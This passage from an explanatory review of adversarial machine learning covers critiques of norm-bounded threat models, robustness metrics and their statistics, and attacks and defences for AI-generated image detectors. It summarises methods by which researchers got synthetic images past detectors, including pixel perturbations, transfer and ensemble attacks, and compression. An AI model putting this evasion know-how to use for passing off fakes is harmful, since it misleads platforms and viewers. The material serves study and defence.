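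This argument rests on a search that found nothing, so one good counterexample would weaken it. Gilmer and colleagues also accept that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny or go undetected for longer. But if an invisible change fails, the attacker can try a visible one or another starting point.

A few months later, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) offered a counterexample in *AdVersarial*, which studied ad blockers that recognize advertisements by their appearance. They called the research setting "entirely appropriate" for these blockers. The blocker runs in the user's browser, so an advertising network can download it and attack it with full knowledge. The network has to display the advertisement its client paid for and can't keep drawing new ones until one gets through. It also doesn't want to spoil the page for the user. The researchers made imperceptible changes that fooled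 all seven visual detectors they tested. In one attack, a Facebook user uploads an altered picture that makes the blocker hide someone else's post.

This is a good example of an attacker with a fixed starting point, but a weaker one of an attacker who needs the change to be invisible, because a faint pattern on an advertisement would probably bother few users. The ad network would prefer an invisible change but could use a visible one, and Gilmer and colleagues had already allowed for attackers of this kind.

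Experience inside a large company supports the critique. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Microsoft, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they concluded that most relevant attackers either can't make tiny changes to the input or don't need to limit themselves to them. Simpler attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. Many of the weaknesses they found came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so a more accurate model would not have fixed them. The paper doesn't identify the systems, so outsiders can't check how typical those systems were.

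### Changing the background of a digit

Gilmer and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker no longer has to be subtle. They used the best-defended MNIST network of the time, from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Its designers had trained it against changes up to 0.3 in the L-infinity norm, and many researchers had failed to break it within that limit.

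The new attack had to leave the digit readable. Gilmer and colleagues marked every pixel brighter than 0.7, and every pixel within two steps of such a pixel, as the foreground. The attacker could change all the other pixels by any amount. The altered pictures show a clear digit on a cluttered background, and the network's accuracy on them was 0%.

A second attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle and used no information about the network. The median number of tries before the network made an error was six.

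Gilmer and colleagues called the first result unsurprising, since nobody had trained the network to handle such changes. A designer could add lines and cluttered backgrounds to the training pictures, but the attacker could then try something else. The experiment does show that a larger norm budget would not solve this problem. A budget large enough to include the background changes would also include pictures of other digits, and no classifier could be robust to all of those.

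Random changes can fool classifiers on photographs too. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post about the critique, quotes a finding that the worst of ten random shifts and rotations cut accuracy by 72% on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet. Its author would worry about internet trolls trying "all sorts of stupid things" before worrying about an expert who computes gradients.

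### Basic research and a necessary condition

Gilmer and colleagues aimed their critique at papers that claim to improve security. They did not object to studying small perturbations for other reasons, and suggested presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, added in a footnote that this work is useful basic research and may later matter for security. In 2014 he had helped establish the norm-bounded problem as a toy problem that was easy to score, hoping that a solution would carry over to harder problems. According to the 2018 paper, this had not happened. The best defences trained directly on the score, and their robustness did not seem to extend to other kinds of attack.

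Another argument for the setting is that resistance to small changes is necessary for security, even if it is not sufficient. An attacker with more freedom can also make small changes, so a classifier that fails against them fails against that attacker too. This holds for an attacker who uploads a file and controls every pixel. It is less convincing for one who has to hold an object in front of a camera and may be unable to produce the exact pattern. A defence that resists small changes by giving up clean accuracy may also make the whole system easier to attack.

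Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, put more weight on how easy the setting is to measure. Two of the four authors are Carlini and Tramèr, who broke many of the defences described earlier. They call robustness within a norm a "necessary but not sufficient" condition and accept that it is a toy problem. But success is clearly defined as a wrong label within a stated budget, gradients give a strong automatic attack, and researchers can compare two defences by one number.

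Attacks on large language models have none of these advantages. The attacker may submit any text, people disagree about which outputs count as harmful, and human experts still find better attacks than automatic searches do. Rando and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers seeking scientific understanding look for similarly narrow, well-defined problems. They accept vaguer problems in work on real-world security, as long as the potential harm is clear, and they want each paper to state which of the two aims it has.

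They also consider the toy problem largely unsolved after a decade of work, and the CIFAR-10 record of only 75.28% supports this. They worry that a field that can't solve it has little hope of solving harder problems. They discuss the opposite view too, that researchers moved on from the toy problem because they were finally ready to face real attackers.

### Submitting unmodified pictures

The simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe changes nothing. In the test-set attack, the attacker submits ordinary random pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. If the classifier's clean accuracy is a, the chance of at least one error in k independent draws is

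$$1-a^k$$

The most robust CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, so the probability that it misclassifies at least one of 20 randomly drawn pictures is about 73%. For the best undefended classifier, which Bunzel lists at 99.5%, the probability is only about 10%. The defended network is therefore much weaker against this attacker. Gilmer and colleagues point out that many defences raise the error rate on clean pictures and so make this attack easier.

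The attacker can then submit the same mistake again and again. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calculated the damage for a classifier with an error rate of r and an attacker who may submit m inputs. On average the first mistake takes 1/r tries, and every later input repeats it, so the error rate under attack is about

$$\tilde r = \frac{m-1/r}{m}$$

With a clean error rate of 2% and 10,000 inputs, the attacker needs about 50 tries to find an error and then causes one on every remaining input, for an overall error rate of 99.5%. Goodfellow estimates that keeping the overall rate to 5% would require a clean error rate of roughly 1 in 10,000.

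Even that is too optimistic, because the formula assumes every attacker waits the average time to find a mistake. At a clean error rate of 1 in 10,000, an attacker with 10,000 tries finds a mistake nearly two-thirds of the time, often early on. Averaged over all attackers, more than a third of the inputs would be errors. Keeping the average at 5% would require a rate of about 1 in 100,000.

Goodfellow therefore doubts that accuracy alone will be enough. Making the classifier's answers random doesn't solve the problem either. If the right label is not the most likely answer for some input, the attacker can repeat that input and get an error at least half the time. He recommends classifiers that keep changing after deployment, so that a mistake an attacker has found may not work later. A simpler protection is to stop responding after several suspicious inputs, as Evtimov and colleagues suggest.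 They found that even attackers with full knowledge of a system seldom succeeded on their first attempt.

Whether an attacker can keep trying depends on the situation. Goodfellow imagines a guarded building where a camera checks each visitor's face against a list of people allowed in. An intruder wears glasses with a pattern designed to fool the system. If the system detects the trick, the guard may arrest the intruder, who therefore has little chance to experiment. The average score is informative in this case because it estimates the share of people who could get in with the right glasses, and a low share would discourage attempts. But if the intruder's organization can buy the same system and test it in private, it can look for a member whose face works, and robustness only makes that person harder to find.

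### When robustness is worth the lost accuracy

Gilmer and colleagues concluded that a defence which lowers clean accuracy should be assumed to make a system less secure. Goodfellow disagreed in a subsection of the same paper that gives only his view. His co-authors expected a classifier with errors across a larger part of the input space to be easier to attack. He replied that the size of that region is mostly irrelevant, and that it matters more whether an attacker can easily find the errors, repeat them and transfer them to other classifiers. The fast gradient sign method reaches only a tiny part of the input space, yet most undefended networks misclassify nearly every point it produces.

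Goodfellow proposed choosing a classifier by the conditions it will face in use. Assuming that no attacker ever appears is usually too optimistic, and assuming that every input comes from one is too pessimistic. Suppose that attackers supply a share p of the inputs, each with the worst perturbation within the budget, and that every error costs the same. The best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, with a robust accuracy of 0%, and the most robust one are then equally accurate when

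$$99.5\,(1-p) = 93.6\,(1-p) + 75.28\,p$$

This gives p = 5.9/81.18, or about 7.3%. The defended network makes fewer errors only if attacks make up more than that share of all inputs.

The 2018 paper reproduces a similar calculation by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, in which a network defended with adversarial logit pairing did better than an undefended one when the attack share was above 7.1%. The two figures are close only by coincidence, since the networks and attacks differ. Their plot also included a network trained with PGD, which was more accurate on clean pictures than the logit-pairing network and more robust than the undefended one, but at every attack share one of those two did better.

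The record CIFAR-10 network is an unusually favourable case. The next table shows the same calculation for the average robust classifier in each of Bunzel's four groups, again assuming that the undefended classifier misclassifies every attacked input. The last two columns give the attack share above which the robust classifier makes fewer errors than the undefended one.

| Dataset and budget | Average robust accuracy | Against the best ordinary classifier | Against the same or a related architecture |
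|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 53.4% | 18% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 76.4% | 9% | 4% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 32.1% | 48% | 35% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 46.7% | 28% | 15% |

On CIFAR-100, attackers would have to supply almost half of the inputs before the average robust classifier became a better choice than the best ordinary one.

These shares depend heavily on how harmful an error caused by an attacker is compared with an ordinary one. If it is ten times as harmful, the break-even share for the record network falls from 7.3% to 0.8%. If it is a tenth as harmful, the share rises to 44%. The calculation also assumes that every attacker has full access to the classifier. Against weaker attackers, the undefended classifier would get some answers right, so the defended one would need a higher attack share to be worthwhile. If the attackers don't stay within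 the budget, as in the MNIST experiment, robust accuracy is the wrong number to use in the equation.

### Weak classes and small test sets

An average over random pictures can also hide a class on which the classifier is much less robust. A robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 is consistent with 45% on cats and 78.6% on each of the other nine classes. This makes little difference to an attacker who receives a random picture, but an attacker who can choose the class would start with a picture of a cat.

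Differences of this size do occur. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, cite earlier work in which one network's robust accuracy varied by more than 30 points between classes. They also scored 17 defended CIFAR-10 networks, based on how far the right label's probability exceeds any other label's. The score is meant as a lower bound on the L2 perturbation needed to change the label. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 networks, and cars had the highest in 10. Shah and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the weakness comes from the pictures and not from a particular training method.

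They also found larger gaps between the best and worst classes in networks that were more robust overall. This may be partly arithmetic, because a network whose scores are all close to zero can't have a large gap. The score doesn't directly measure robust accuracy, since it involves no attack and they computed it on artificially generated pictures. But *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) also describes evidence that adversarial training can create severe differences between classes while raising the average.

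Training can reduce these differences. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) presents a method that gives more weight to weak classes. The method substantially improved a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack on cats and deer, the two most vulnerable classes, and slightly lowered it on some of the strongest classes. Ranking by average accuracy gives designers little reason to make this tradeoff.

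A score also depends on which pictures happen to be in the test. If a classifier's true accuracy is q, the standard error of a measurement on n random pictures is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

For a robust accuracy of 75% on 1,000 pictures, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 2.7 points either way. Using the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 pictures reduces the margin to about 0.8 points. Researchers often use 1,000 pictures because strong attacks are slow, but a test of that size can't reliably separate two defences that differ by a point or two, unless both are tested on the same pictures and fail on nearly the same ones. The margin for a single class is much wider, at about 10 points either way for a class such as cats, with about 100 of the 1,000 pictures and an accuracy near 45%.

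An attacker may still find errors in a classifier with a perfect test score. If a classifier makes no errors on 1,000 random pictures, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who submitted another 1,000 pictures would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The 0.3% bound accounts only for sampling error, not for perturbations that a weak attack misses.

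### Averaging over perturbations instead

Robust accuracy averages over pictures but takes the worst perturbation for each one. Probabilistic robustness averages over perturbations as well. For a picture x with true label y, it is the chance that a random perturbation leaves the answer correct:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x,\varepsilon) = P_{\delta}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

The evaluator chooses the distribution of δ, for example by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to each colour value. Supporters of this measure argue that many applications can tolerate a few harmful perturbations if they are rare enough. But its result can differ greatly from the worst case. In the linear classifier worked through by hand, the worst perturbation moved the score 55 times as far as a random one of the same size.

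*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 ways of training a classifier under both measures, using 229 networks and seven datasets. The table shows some of the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training used a budget of about 8/255, or 0.03, and the larger budget of 0.12 is about 31 levels out of 255. Zhang and colleagues calculate probabilistic robustness only over pictures that the network labels correctly without a perturbation, so the last two columns multiply it by clean accuracy to give the approximate share of *all* test pictures that the network labels correctly under random noise.

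| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | PR at 0.03 | PR at 0.12 | All pictures, 0.03 | All pictures, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| worst of several random perturbations | 89.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 88.7% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
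| clean logit pairing | 81.5% | 49.1% | 99.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% | 77.0% |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 99.6% | 94.7% | 87.2% | 82.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

Clean logit pairing does best under AutoAttack, with TRADES just behind at 49.0%. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the network's outputs for the clean and the attacked picture. KL-PGD computes its attacks as TRADES does but trains on them with the ordinary loss. AT-PR has the highest probabilistic robustness. It runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest surrounding region of errors, so it takes more than five times as long as standard PGD training.

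Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for methods designed to improve it. This is true of the pictures each network already gets right. They exclude the others because a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense. But the score then leaves out the accuracy lost through adversarial training. Over all pictures, the network trained on random noise is about ten points more accurate than the one trained with PGD at 0.03, but 13 points less accurate at 0.12.

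A network trained on Gaussian noise kept a clean accuracy of 93.3% and had a probabilistic robustness of 85.3% at 0.12. Over all pictures, that robustness comes to 79.6%, the same as for PGD training. Someone worried only about random disturbances could therefore avoid most of PGD training's loss in clean accuracy by using Gaussian noise instead.

Neither kind of noise training helps against an attacker who can compute gradients. The network trained on uniform noise still has zero robust accuracy. Training on the worst of several random perturbations gives 33.5% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, but a Carlini-Wagner attack reduces that to zero.

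A second measure in *PRBench* is stricter. It is the share of correctly labelled pictures whose probabilistic robustness is at least 1 − ρ, where ρ is the failure rate the user will accept. At a budget of 0.03 and a ρ of 1%, this share is 89.8% for the ordinary network and 98.0% for the PGD network. A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for a camera with a noisy sensor. But if a picture has a 1% failure rate, an attacker who can submit 100 noisy copies of it has a 63% chance of getting at least one misclassified, without computing any gradients.

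## Detectors of AI-generated images

Someone who wants a synthetic picture they made to pass as a photograph matches the research setting more closely than most attackers do, because they start with a particular picture and visible damage would make viewers suspicious. Companies sell detectors meant to catch such pictures, and a social network could run one on every upload. A detector gives each picture x a score f(x), which should be high for generated pictures, and classifies x as fake if the score reaches a threshold.

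### What detectors learn

Most detectors are image classifiers trained on photographs and generated pictures. They can learn any pattern that separates the two, including patterns too faint for people to see. Many older generators, for example, enlarged a small picture in stages, which left a regular pattern that a classifier could detect. Other detectors build on CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with captions. Their designers leave CLIP unchanged and train only a small classifier on the features it extracts, so that the detector depends less on the quirks of one generator.

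Some detectors need no training on fakes at all. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, generate a compressed description of a picture and then turn it into pixels. They do this with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder E compresses pictures and a decoder D rebuilds them. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, explain that an autoencoder usually rebuilds its own model's pictures more accurately than photographs. The detector therefore computes the reconstruction error

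$$\Delta(x) = d\big(x,\,D(E(x))\big)$$

where d is usually LPIPS, the learned measure of similarity, and treats a small error as a sign that the picture is fake.

A trained detector can also learn incidental features of its training data. *Déjà VAE* (2026) points out that in GenImage, a large benchmark, the photographs are JPEG files and the generated images are PNG files, so a classifier could score well just by recognizing JPEG compression. This may help explain why slight JPEG compression made most existing detectors call generated images real in *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025). But according to *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025), JPEG compression also adds a grid pattern that can obscure the genuine traces a generator leaves.

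### How to score a detector

The usual score is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn fake gets a higher score than a randomly drawn photograph:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(f(x_{\text{fake}}) > f(x_{\text{real}})\big)$$

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and a guessing one has 0.5. At 0, every fake looks more real than every photograph.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but anyone who uses a detector has to choose one. Evaluators therefore also set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of photographs, and measure the share of fakes it catches. A detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss many fakes at this threshold. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024; accepted at a 2026 security conference) tested four detectors with an average AUROC of 0.875.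 At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detectors caught only 59.7% of the fakes.

Even a 5% false positive rate produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploads are fake and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 real photographs, so only about 15% of the flagged pictures are fake.

### The detectors of 2020

*Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) mainly attacks a detector by Wang and colleagues, who trained it on 720,000 images, half of them photographs and half made by one generator, ProGAN. The detector also recognized images from ten other generators, and its AUROC of 0.97 stayed above 0.94 after blurring and JPEG compression.

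With full access to the detector, Carlini and Farid cut its detection rate to 50%, at a 5% false-alarm rate, using a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.02. A norm of 0.1 cut the rate to 0.1%. Fooling an ImageNet classifier of the same design to a similar degree took a perturbation more than 16 times as large. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a norm of 0.02 is about a hundredth of a level per value, so saving the picture as an ordinary file erased the attack. Carlini and Farid therefore switched to changes of one whole level, the smallest that such a file can store. Changing 1% of the pixels by one level got half of the fakes past the detector, and changing 4% got 89.7% past it.

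| Change to the fakes | Access to the detector | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| one level at most, in any pixel | full | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| the same visible patch on every picture, covering 1% of it | full | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| one fixed setting of the generator's fine details | full | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| one level at most, computed on a substitute detector | none | 0.96 | 0.22 |

Carlini and Farid trained a smaller network as the substitute. It was a worse detector than the target, with an AUROC of 0.85, but perturbations computed on it still transferred to the target. They also attacked a second detector, which looks for frequency patterns, and reduced its detection rate on ProGAN pictures from 99% to 0% by changing the lowest bit of half the pixels.

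Making photographs look fake was harder. Getting half of them misclassified required changing almost 7% of the pixels. When Carlini and Farid averaged the perturbations that disguised fakes, they found a regular pattern aligned with the 8 × 8 blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected that the detector had learned a JPEG artefact in its training data but had not confirmed it.

### Compression, new generators and attacks on current detectors

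Mavali and colleagues attacked four detectors, two that use CLIP and two convolutional networks, all trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The test set had 750 photographs and 750 generated pictures. The attacker had no access to the detector under attack and computed each perturbation on the other three, with a budget of 8/255. At each step the attack resized the picture at random so that the perturbation would not depend on exact pixel positions.

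Mavali and colleagues imitated a social network's processing by shrinking pictures to 75% of their size and applying JPEG compression at quality 50. The heavy version used blur, noise, and stronger shrinking and compression. The table shows a range because the paper gives two sets of AUROC figures for the attacked pictures.

| Pictures | AUROC | Fakes caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 0.88 | 59.7% |
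| ordinary processing | 0.80 | 48.5% |
| heavy processing | 0.67 | 34.8% |
| attacked | 0.00–0.02 | 0.0% |
| attacked, then ordinary processing | 0.02–0.09 | 0.0% |
| attacked, then heavy processing | 0.28–0.44 | 2.1% |

Ordinary processing therefore makes a detector miss about a fifth of the generated images it would otherwise detect, and an attack makes it miss all of them. Processing weakens both the perturbation and the detector.

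These attacks changed both the photographs and the fakes to make each look like the other. That lowers the AUROC more than disguising only the fakes would. But accuracy at a fixed threshold also fell, from 75.8% to 1.1%, which is possible only if nearly every fake passed as a photograph.

Changing the generator reduced detection performance less in the same study. Average AUROC was 0.98 for pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.94 for pictures from GPT-4o, with photographs from the same source in both tests. It fell to 0.71 on Chameleon, whose generated pictures people had mistaken for photographs. Chameleon's photographs also come from a different source, so the generators may not account for the whole drop.

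Other evaluations show larger losses. The review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (September 2026) lists a detector that averages 96% to 98% accuracy on standard benchmarks but 91.0% and 77.7% in two comparisons on 13 unseen models. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested four published detectors on pictures from Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd, saved in the same formats as the matching photographs. Three had an AUROC of 0.68 or less. Retraining on similar data raised all four to between 0.84 and 0.99, so the detectors could learn the new traces from examples. A study of pictures from 4,803 models, cited in *REALIS* (2026), found that detectors generalized better to unseen generators as the number and diversity of training generators grew.

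Retraining didn't make the detectors in *RAID* robust. White-box attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 reduced the AUROC of all seven detectors in the main experiment to 0.03 or less. Perturbations computed on the other six detectors reduced each detector's AUROC to between 0.05 and 0.45. Random noise with the same limit had little effect, so the drop came from optimizing the perturbations.

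A perturbation computed on a single detector worked mainly on detectors of similar design. Perturbations computed on CLIP-based detectors fooled other CLIP-based detectors but hardly affected two of the convolutional networks. An attacker who combined detectors of several designs didn't need to know which design the target used. Eddoubi and colleagues also tried the combined attack on five newer detectors that hadn't been used to compute it. It lowered the detectors' AUROC from 0.70–0.93 on clean images to 0.29–0.71.

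Commercial detectors are more accurate on clean pictures, but the one that Mavali and colleagues tested, HIVE, was also vulnerable to attack. On 200 pictures, its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.77, and its detection rate at 5% false alarms fell from 99% to 30%. The company confirmed the results. On the Chameleon pictures, raising the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255 increased HIVE's detection of fakes from 72% to 82%, but it also labelled more photographs as fake. The detector seems to have treated the stronger perturbation itself as a sign of a synthetic image. The sample is small, but a larger budget evidently doesn't always help a fake evade detection.

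### When the attacker has the detector's main component

Some detectors measure reconstruction error instead of using a trained classifier. An attacker can still raise that error directly by maximizing the distance between the picture and its reconstruction. If the picture came from an open model, the attacker already has the autoencoder, so keeping the detector secret hides very little.

Demchenko and colleagues tested adversarial attacks on three detectors of AI-generated images, using 300 pictures from Midjourney v5, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. They changed only the fakes and compared them with 100 untouched photographs. At a perturbation budget of 3/255 or 4/255, the AUROC fell to 0.5 or below, so the detectors did no better than guessing. Light JPEG compression of the attacked pictures helped the detectors slightly, but stronger compression removed that benefit.

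The attack that increased the error directly was more effective but changed the pictures more. At 3/255, the LPIPS distance from the original was about 0.38 for this attack and 0.24 for an attack on the encoder's compressed description.

### How well the two constraints fit

Gilmer and colleagues asked in 2018 whether a real attacker is limited to small perturbations, and Carlini and Farid firmly answered no. Their example was Andrew Walz, a fictional candidate for the US Congress whom a 17-year-old student invented and Twitter verified. His profile picture came from a website that generates faces. Any other realistic face would have worked, so if a detector had rejected the first one, the student could have uploaded another.

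An attacker can also try the test-set attack on a detector, with the detection rate in place of clean accuracy. At the 59.7% detection rate of the four research detectors, an attacker who submits five unmodified pictures has a 92% chance of getting at least one past. HIVE detects 99% of clean pictures, which lowers the chance to 5%. Both figures hold only if the detector's mistakes are independent. Pictures from one generator may share the same trace, in which case a detector that catches the first will probably catch the rest. Switching generators would be a better way to get an independent draw. The attacker also has to learn which picture passed, and a platform can close an account after a few rejections.

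Other fakes leave the forger less choice. A forged picture of a particular person at a particular event has to show both, though the forger can usually still vary the pixels. A picture already in circulation can't be replaced. Eddoubi and colleagues mention a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon that affected the stock market in 2023. Its maker needed the building and the smoke but could have chosen among many versions of the scene.

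The second constraint is looser still, because viewers of a new synthetic picture have no original to compare it with. The result only has to look natural, so the attacker can crop it, change its colours or let it look like an old phone photograph. For human observers, it has to pass the lone-image test but not the comparison test. Carlini and Farid report that ordinary resizing, cropping or recompression often lowers the detection rate by more than ten percentage points without any adversarial calculation. Their attack on the generator's settings doesn't start from a finished picture, and the faces it produced looked as realistic as other synthetic faces.

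The recent studies measured visual quality by comparing each attacked picture with its original, using SSIM and LPIPS. In *RAID*, the average SSIM was 0.85 at 8/255 and 0.63 at 16/255, where 1 means identical. Eddoubi and colleagues reasonably decline to call these changes imperceptible. However, a picture with a low SSIM might still look like an ordinary grainy photograph, and one with a high SSIM might have a suspicious pattern in a clear sky. Asking people to judge the altered pictures without seeing the originals would show which ones could deceive them.

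Carlini and Farid note that a forger who knows the detector has the advantage for the first hours or days after an image is posted, when most people see it. A fact-checker who examines the image months later may know which generators and tricks were in use at the time, and the forger can no longer respond. The detector could therefore help the fact-checker even if it was useless to the platform when the image was posted.

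A good evaluation would therefore specify what the picture must show, limit the number of attempts, and let the attacker choose the generator. It would apply the platform's compression to the pictures and report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate the platform could tolerate. The threshold should be set using ordinary photographs processed in the same way. Current benchmarks cover parts of this. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) used ten generators in its private test, including Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 1.5, with 24 kinds of transformation. *Déjà VAE* reports both the average detection rate and the rate for the generator that is hardest to detect. The second figure is more informative when the attacker can choose the generator. Tests with small perturbations should remain a minimum requirement, but a detector that passes them could still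 fail against a different generator or a simple crop.

### Adversarial training of detectors

Adversarial training, the most successful defence on CIFAR-10, can fail completely for detectors of AI-generated images. In *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied several versions of it to six detectors on two datasets. Accuracy stayed around 50% on both clean and attacked images, no better than guessing. A network of the same design could still learn to tell dogs from cats under adversarial training.

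They analyse the failure with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Z be the network's internal description of a clean picture, ΔZ the change that an attack makes to it, and Y the true label. The information that the description of the attacked picture carries about the label is then approximately

$$I(Z+\Delta Z;\,Y) \approx I(Z;\,Y) + I(\Delta Z;\,Y\mid Z)$$

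The second term stayed low during training on dogs and cats, but both terms stayed low on generated pictures, so the network learned almost nothing about the label even from clean pictures. This describes the collapse more than it explains it, since any network that guesses has an I(Z; Y) near zero. A simpler explanation is that the traces of a generator are smaller than the budget. If an attacker can erase them all with changes of 8/255, a detector has nothing reliable left to learn, whereas a cat's ears are much harder to erase. The one-level attacks of 2020 are consistent with this explanation.

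Mavali and colleagues had more success with a version of CLIP that other researchers had adversarially trained on general pictures, at a budget of 2/255 or 4/255. They trained only its final layer to detect fakes. The table shows the results with the same attack as before, at 8/255.

| CLIP version | Clean AUROC | Clean fakes caught | Attacked AUROC | Attacked fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
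| ordinary | 0.91 | 65.9% | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| trained at 2/255 | 0.88 | 62.4% | 0.61 | 16.9% |
| trained at 4/255 | 0.84 | 54.4% | 0.72 | 29.7% |

The paper's text gives higher AUROC figures under attack, 0.69 and 0.76. The more robust version's detection rate on clean pictures is 11.5 percentage points lower, and it still misses 70% of the attacked fakes. The attacker computed the perturbations on other detectors, and a white-box attack would probably do more damage, as it did on CIFAR-10.

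### Defences without retraining, and ensembles

Zhang and colleagues propose TRIM, a method that corrects the detector's labels without changing the detector. Successful white-box attacks tend to make the detector extremely certain, while black-box ones tend to make it unusually uncertain, so TRIM reverses the label when the certainty falls outside a normal range. Otherwise it blurs and crops the picture, runs the detector again, and reverses the original label if the output changes too much.

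Zhang and colleagues report improvements of about 34% and 29% over the best earlier defence on two datasets, with clean accuracy close to the original. They also designed attacks against their own method, a test that many earlier defences lacked. But reversing labels creates a new risk, because a fake that the detector rates as fake with extreme certainty would also fall outside the normal range and be labelled real. Independent tests matter here because The Odds Are Odd, which also measured how scores changed under noise, looked sound until outsiders attacked it.

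*Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) adversarially trains a detector on the difference between each image, clean or attacked, and a diffusion model's reconstruction of it.

Combining several detectors provides limited protection. The reconstruction detectors that Demchenko and colleagues attacked can use several autoencoders and keep the smallest error. Perturbations computed against one autoencoder also raised the error of the others, so the ensemble failed too. Sometimes the ensemble was worse than its best member even on clean pictures, because newer autoencoders also rebuild photographs well. A mix of CLIP-based and convolutional detectors would probably stop an attacker who uses one substitute model, since such attacks transfer poorly between designs, but the combined attack in *RAID* would defeat that protection.

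Results for a detector called RDD suggest that combining several measurements works better if one of them improves under attack. RDD has an optional second score, which tests how well a diffusion model can remove noise from the picture's compressed description. This score was almost useless on unattacked Midjourney pictures, but it improved as the perturbation grew, because the attack moved the picture away from what the model had learned. Adding the score made the detector more robust to the attack on the encoder, but helped much less against the direct attack on reconstruction error. The test used 100 pictures, and the attacks did not target the second score.

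### Provenance records

Provenance records identify an image's source without a classifier. A camera or image generator attaches a signed statement of where the file came from, and anyone can check the signature with the signer's public key. An attacker can't forge a secure signature by adjusting pixels, because the check doesn't depend on a learned decision boundary. If the record includes a cryptographic hash of the file, even a small change to the picture breaks the match.

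Mavali and colleagues point out that the protection requires everyone involved to adopt the same standard, while an attacker can use their own generator or delete the record. A missing record therefore proves little as long as most genuine photographs don't have one. A valid signature can also mislead, for example if someone uses a signing camera to photograph a fake on a screen.

Watermarks, which generators hide in the pixels, can survive the loss of a file's metadata. But a program still has to detect the mark, and attackers can try to perturb the picture until the program misses it. Mavali and colleagues discuss these limits but don't measure them, so their study doesn't show whether signatures or watermarks would catch more fakes than a detector. Signatures are most useful for confirming that a photograph is genuine. For example, a newspaper that accepts only signed pictures from its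 own photographers doesn't need to recognize every fake.
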